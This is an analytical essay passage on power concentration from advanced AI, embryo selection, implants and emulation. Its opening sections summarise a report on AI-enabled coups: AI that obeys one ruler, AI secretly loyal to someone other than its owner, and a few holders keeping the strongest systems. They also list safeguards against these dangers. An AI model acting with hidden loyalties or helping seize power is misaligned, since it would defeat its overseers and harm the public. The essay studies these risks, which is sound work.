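*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines the danger that people could use AI to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and any of them can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

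AI soldiers and officials might not refuse orders. If they could do all the work people do for a government and obeyed one person, that person could rule without anyone else's cooperation. Strikes would achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' work. Davidson and colleagues also consider AI that secretly serves someone other than its official owner, and a small group that keeps the most capable systems to itself. All three dangers require AI much more capable than any that existed when they wrote, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it.

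Even a complete solution to the technical alignment problem wouldn't remove the danger, because an AI aligned with one person would be ideal for a dictator and could leave everyone else powerless.

Biological augmentation doesn't remove the need for cooperation in the same way. A president with 500 enhanced advisers would still need an army, and the advisers could resign or talk to the newspapers. The advisers might be more persuasive, but they would still need other people to agree. Emulation lacks this safeguard, because a ruler who could run a million copies of his most devoted follower would have helpers who had human motives but were very unlikely to refuse him.

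Davidson and colleagues want developers to let outsiders test AI for hidden loyalties and to train it to refuse to help with coups. They want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that no single person directs enough of it to take over. They admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections, but some would be hard for one person to remove. A leader is also less likely to plan a coup without an obvious opportunity.

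### A billion users and a few owners

More than a billion people use AI, but a few companies own the strongest models. These companies decide what a model costs, which requests it refuses and, as with Anthropic's Mythos models, who may use the version with fewer safeguards. They can also end access overnight for people who have relied on an AI tool for years.

The number of users is also a poor measure of who gets most of the work. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could afford to run millions or even billions of AIs, if each needed about as much computing power as a human brain. If a company ran 100 million AIs day and night for its own purposes, it would get 2.4 billion hours of AI work a day. A billion customers using one hour each would get 1 billion. The company's leaders could also direct all their hours at one goal, while the customers would be pursuing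 separate goals.

Sharing the profits more widely wouldn't change this by itself. Pension funds already own large parts of Alphabet and Microsoft, so millions of people benefit when AI makes these companies richer. But they have no say in what the models do, and Alphabet's founders hold special shares that carry about half the votes. A public dividend from AI would also give people income but no control over the models.

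### Who can buy a better embryo

The obstacles to embryo selection are money and law. D'Agostino reports that in 2026 Orchid charged $2,500 to screen each embryo, on top of about $15,000 or more for a cycle of IVF. Screening ten embryos from one cycle would cost about $40,000. Nucleus charged about the same for a plan that combined IVF and screening. If that plan produced ten usable embryos and a gain of 7 IQ points, based on Nucleus's own figures, each expected point would cost about $5,700.

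Little is public about who the customers are, so the best guide is the price, which is nearly half of a typical American household's yearly income before tax. Insurers have little reason to pay for a test that the American Society for Reproductive Medicine considers unproven. Couples who need IVF anyway pay extra only for the screening, and many probably want it mainly to avoid disease. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* reports that Nucleus offers screening for about 2,000 hereditary diseases, as well as predictions of height, eye colour and intelligence.

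The law varies a great deal:

- In the United States, no federal law restricts the traits that parents may select for.
- In Britain, clinics may test embryos only for serious medical conditions that the fertility regulator has approved.
- In Germany, parents need a high risk of serious hereditary disease, miscarriage or stillbirth, and an ethics commission must agree to the test.
- In France, the test is legal only for couples likely to pass on a particularly serious and incurable genetic disease.

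These rules are hard to enforce against people with money. Data protection law entitles British couples to the raw genetic data on their embryos, and some have requested it from their clinic and sent it to an American company for scoring. Others can travel abroad. Strict laws may therefore stop selection from becoming common but leave it mostly to richer families.

Its effect on the population is tiny so far. American clinics reported about 96,000 IVF babies in 2023, or 2.6 per cent of births. If each had gained 7 IQ points, the average IQ of that year's children would have risen by 0.026 × 7, or about 0.2 points. If all of them had been born to the richest tenth of families, the average for that tenth would have risen by 1.8 points. That is much less than the existing gap in test results between rich and poor children.

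The difference could grow because children inherit the gain. If a woman has a 7-point genetic advantage and the father of her children has none, the children get half of it on average. If the father has the same advantage, they get all 7 points, and their parents can select again. Families who kept doing this and married each other would slowly widen their advantage over everyone else. Editing could create the same gap in one generation, and some of the people involved in selection are also working on editing. D'Agostino reports that Nucleus's chief clinical officer co-authored a June 2026 study in which Columbia University researchers edited early embryos with much less damage than before. The technique isn't yet ready for use in pregnancies.

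### Families and countries

Inequality between families is easier to correct, because a government can pay for poor families' treatment with rich families' taxes. Japan's public insurance has covered IVF since 2022, and more than one in ten Japanese babies are now conceived that way. Giving every American family the Nucleus plan would cost about $144 billion a year at today's price, or just under 3 per cent of national health spending.

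Even if a programme offered embryo selection free to everyone, each mother would have to go through hormone injections and an operation to collect her eggs, and most would probably not do that for a few IQ points. Equal access also wouldn't bring equal gains. Scores like Herasight's work less well for African Americans, so a universal programme using one would create a new gap of more than 2 IQ points between their children and children of European ancestry. Before the gains could be equal, geneticists would have to collect much more data from the groups for whom the scores work badly.

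No government can tax and spend across the whole world in this way. Drago and Laine doubt that a country made rich by AI would pay a basic income to foreigners. They also expect it to admit fewer immigrants, because countries admit immigrants largely for their work. A person's prospects might then depend mainly on whether her country had AI companies to tax.

For transformative capability, differences between countries matter more than differences between families. A gap of a few IQ points between rich and poor children is unfair but gives nobody the power to dominate a state. A country with far more capable AI than its rivals might be able to disarm them. Genetic enhancement could also give a country an advantage, but a rival would have about 25 years to respond.

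Public provision therefore solves only part of the problem. It can make enhancement fairer within a country, and it could give everyone access to a good AI tool. But it can't give citizens control over the strongest AI unless their government controls that AI and still answers to them. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would have less reason to answer to them.

### Whether wide distribution is safer

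Distributing the capability more widely makes it harder for one person to dominate everyone else, but it also gives dangerous abilities to more people who might misuse them. If one person in a million would start an epidemic given the means, a billion users would include about 1,000 such people, and safeguards that stopped 99.9 per cent of them would still miss about one.

Suppose one leader in a hundred would seize power given the chance. If a single leader controls the strongest AI, there is a 1 per cent chance of a takeover that nobody can resist. If ten leaders have equally strong AI, the chance that at least one of them would try rises to nearly 10 per cent, but the other nine can resist. If they defeat 19 attempts in 20, the chance of a successful takeover falls to about 0.5 per cent.

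For standalone AI, these examples favour several independent holders over one or a billion. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that developers share their most capable systems with multiple independent groups. Drago and Laine want to go further and put AI in everyone's hands, while also strengthening the world's defences against catastrophes. But even ten holders could be too many, because each might build a misaligned AI by accident, and competition gives all of them a reason to hurry. If alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, it would be safest for nobody to have such AI.

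AI tools can spread more widely at less risk because a company can block dangerous requests and close the accounts of people who keep making them. The tools also help defenders find and repair weaknesses. But blocking requests and closing accounts work only because the company keeps control of the model, so these safeguards also make users more dependent on the company. Publishing a model's weights would end that dependence but also remove most of the protection.

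Wide access to genetic enhancement would enable more people to work on alignment or cure diseases, and would make a hereditary elite less likely. It would also enable more people to design a weapon or build an unaligned AI, and nobody could withdraw their abilities. The danger looks small if enhancement adds only a few IQ points, since millions of people already have the abilities it would produce. The argument for starting with a small number of people is much stronger if enhancement would take them well beyond von Neumann's ability, though a small group would need outsiders who could check its work.

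If millions of people had an implant that could change how they think, a fault or a malicious update could affect them all at once. Having several competing manufacturers would limit the damage, as would a switch that let people disconnect their own implants. Restricting implants to a few people would avoid a mass failure, but it could give those people a large advantage over everyone else.

Emulation is the hardest case. If only one organisation could run emulations, it would have an enormous workforce that nobody else could match. If anyone with enough computers could run them, a criminal could make a thousand copies of a skilled weapons designer, and people could mistreat copies in private with little chance of being caught. A few licensed operators who inspected one another would avoid the worst of both outcomes, provided that nobody stole an emulation file.
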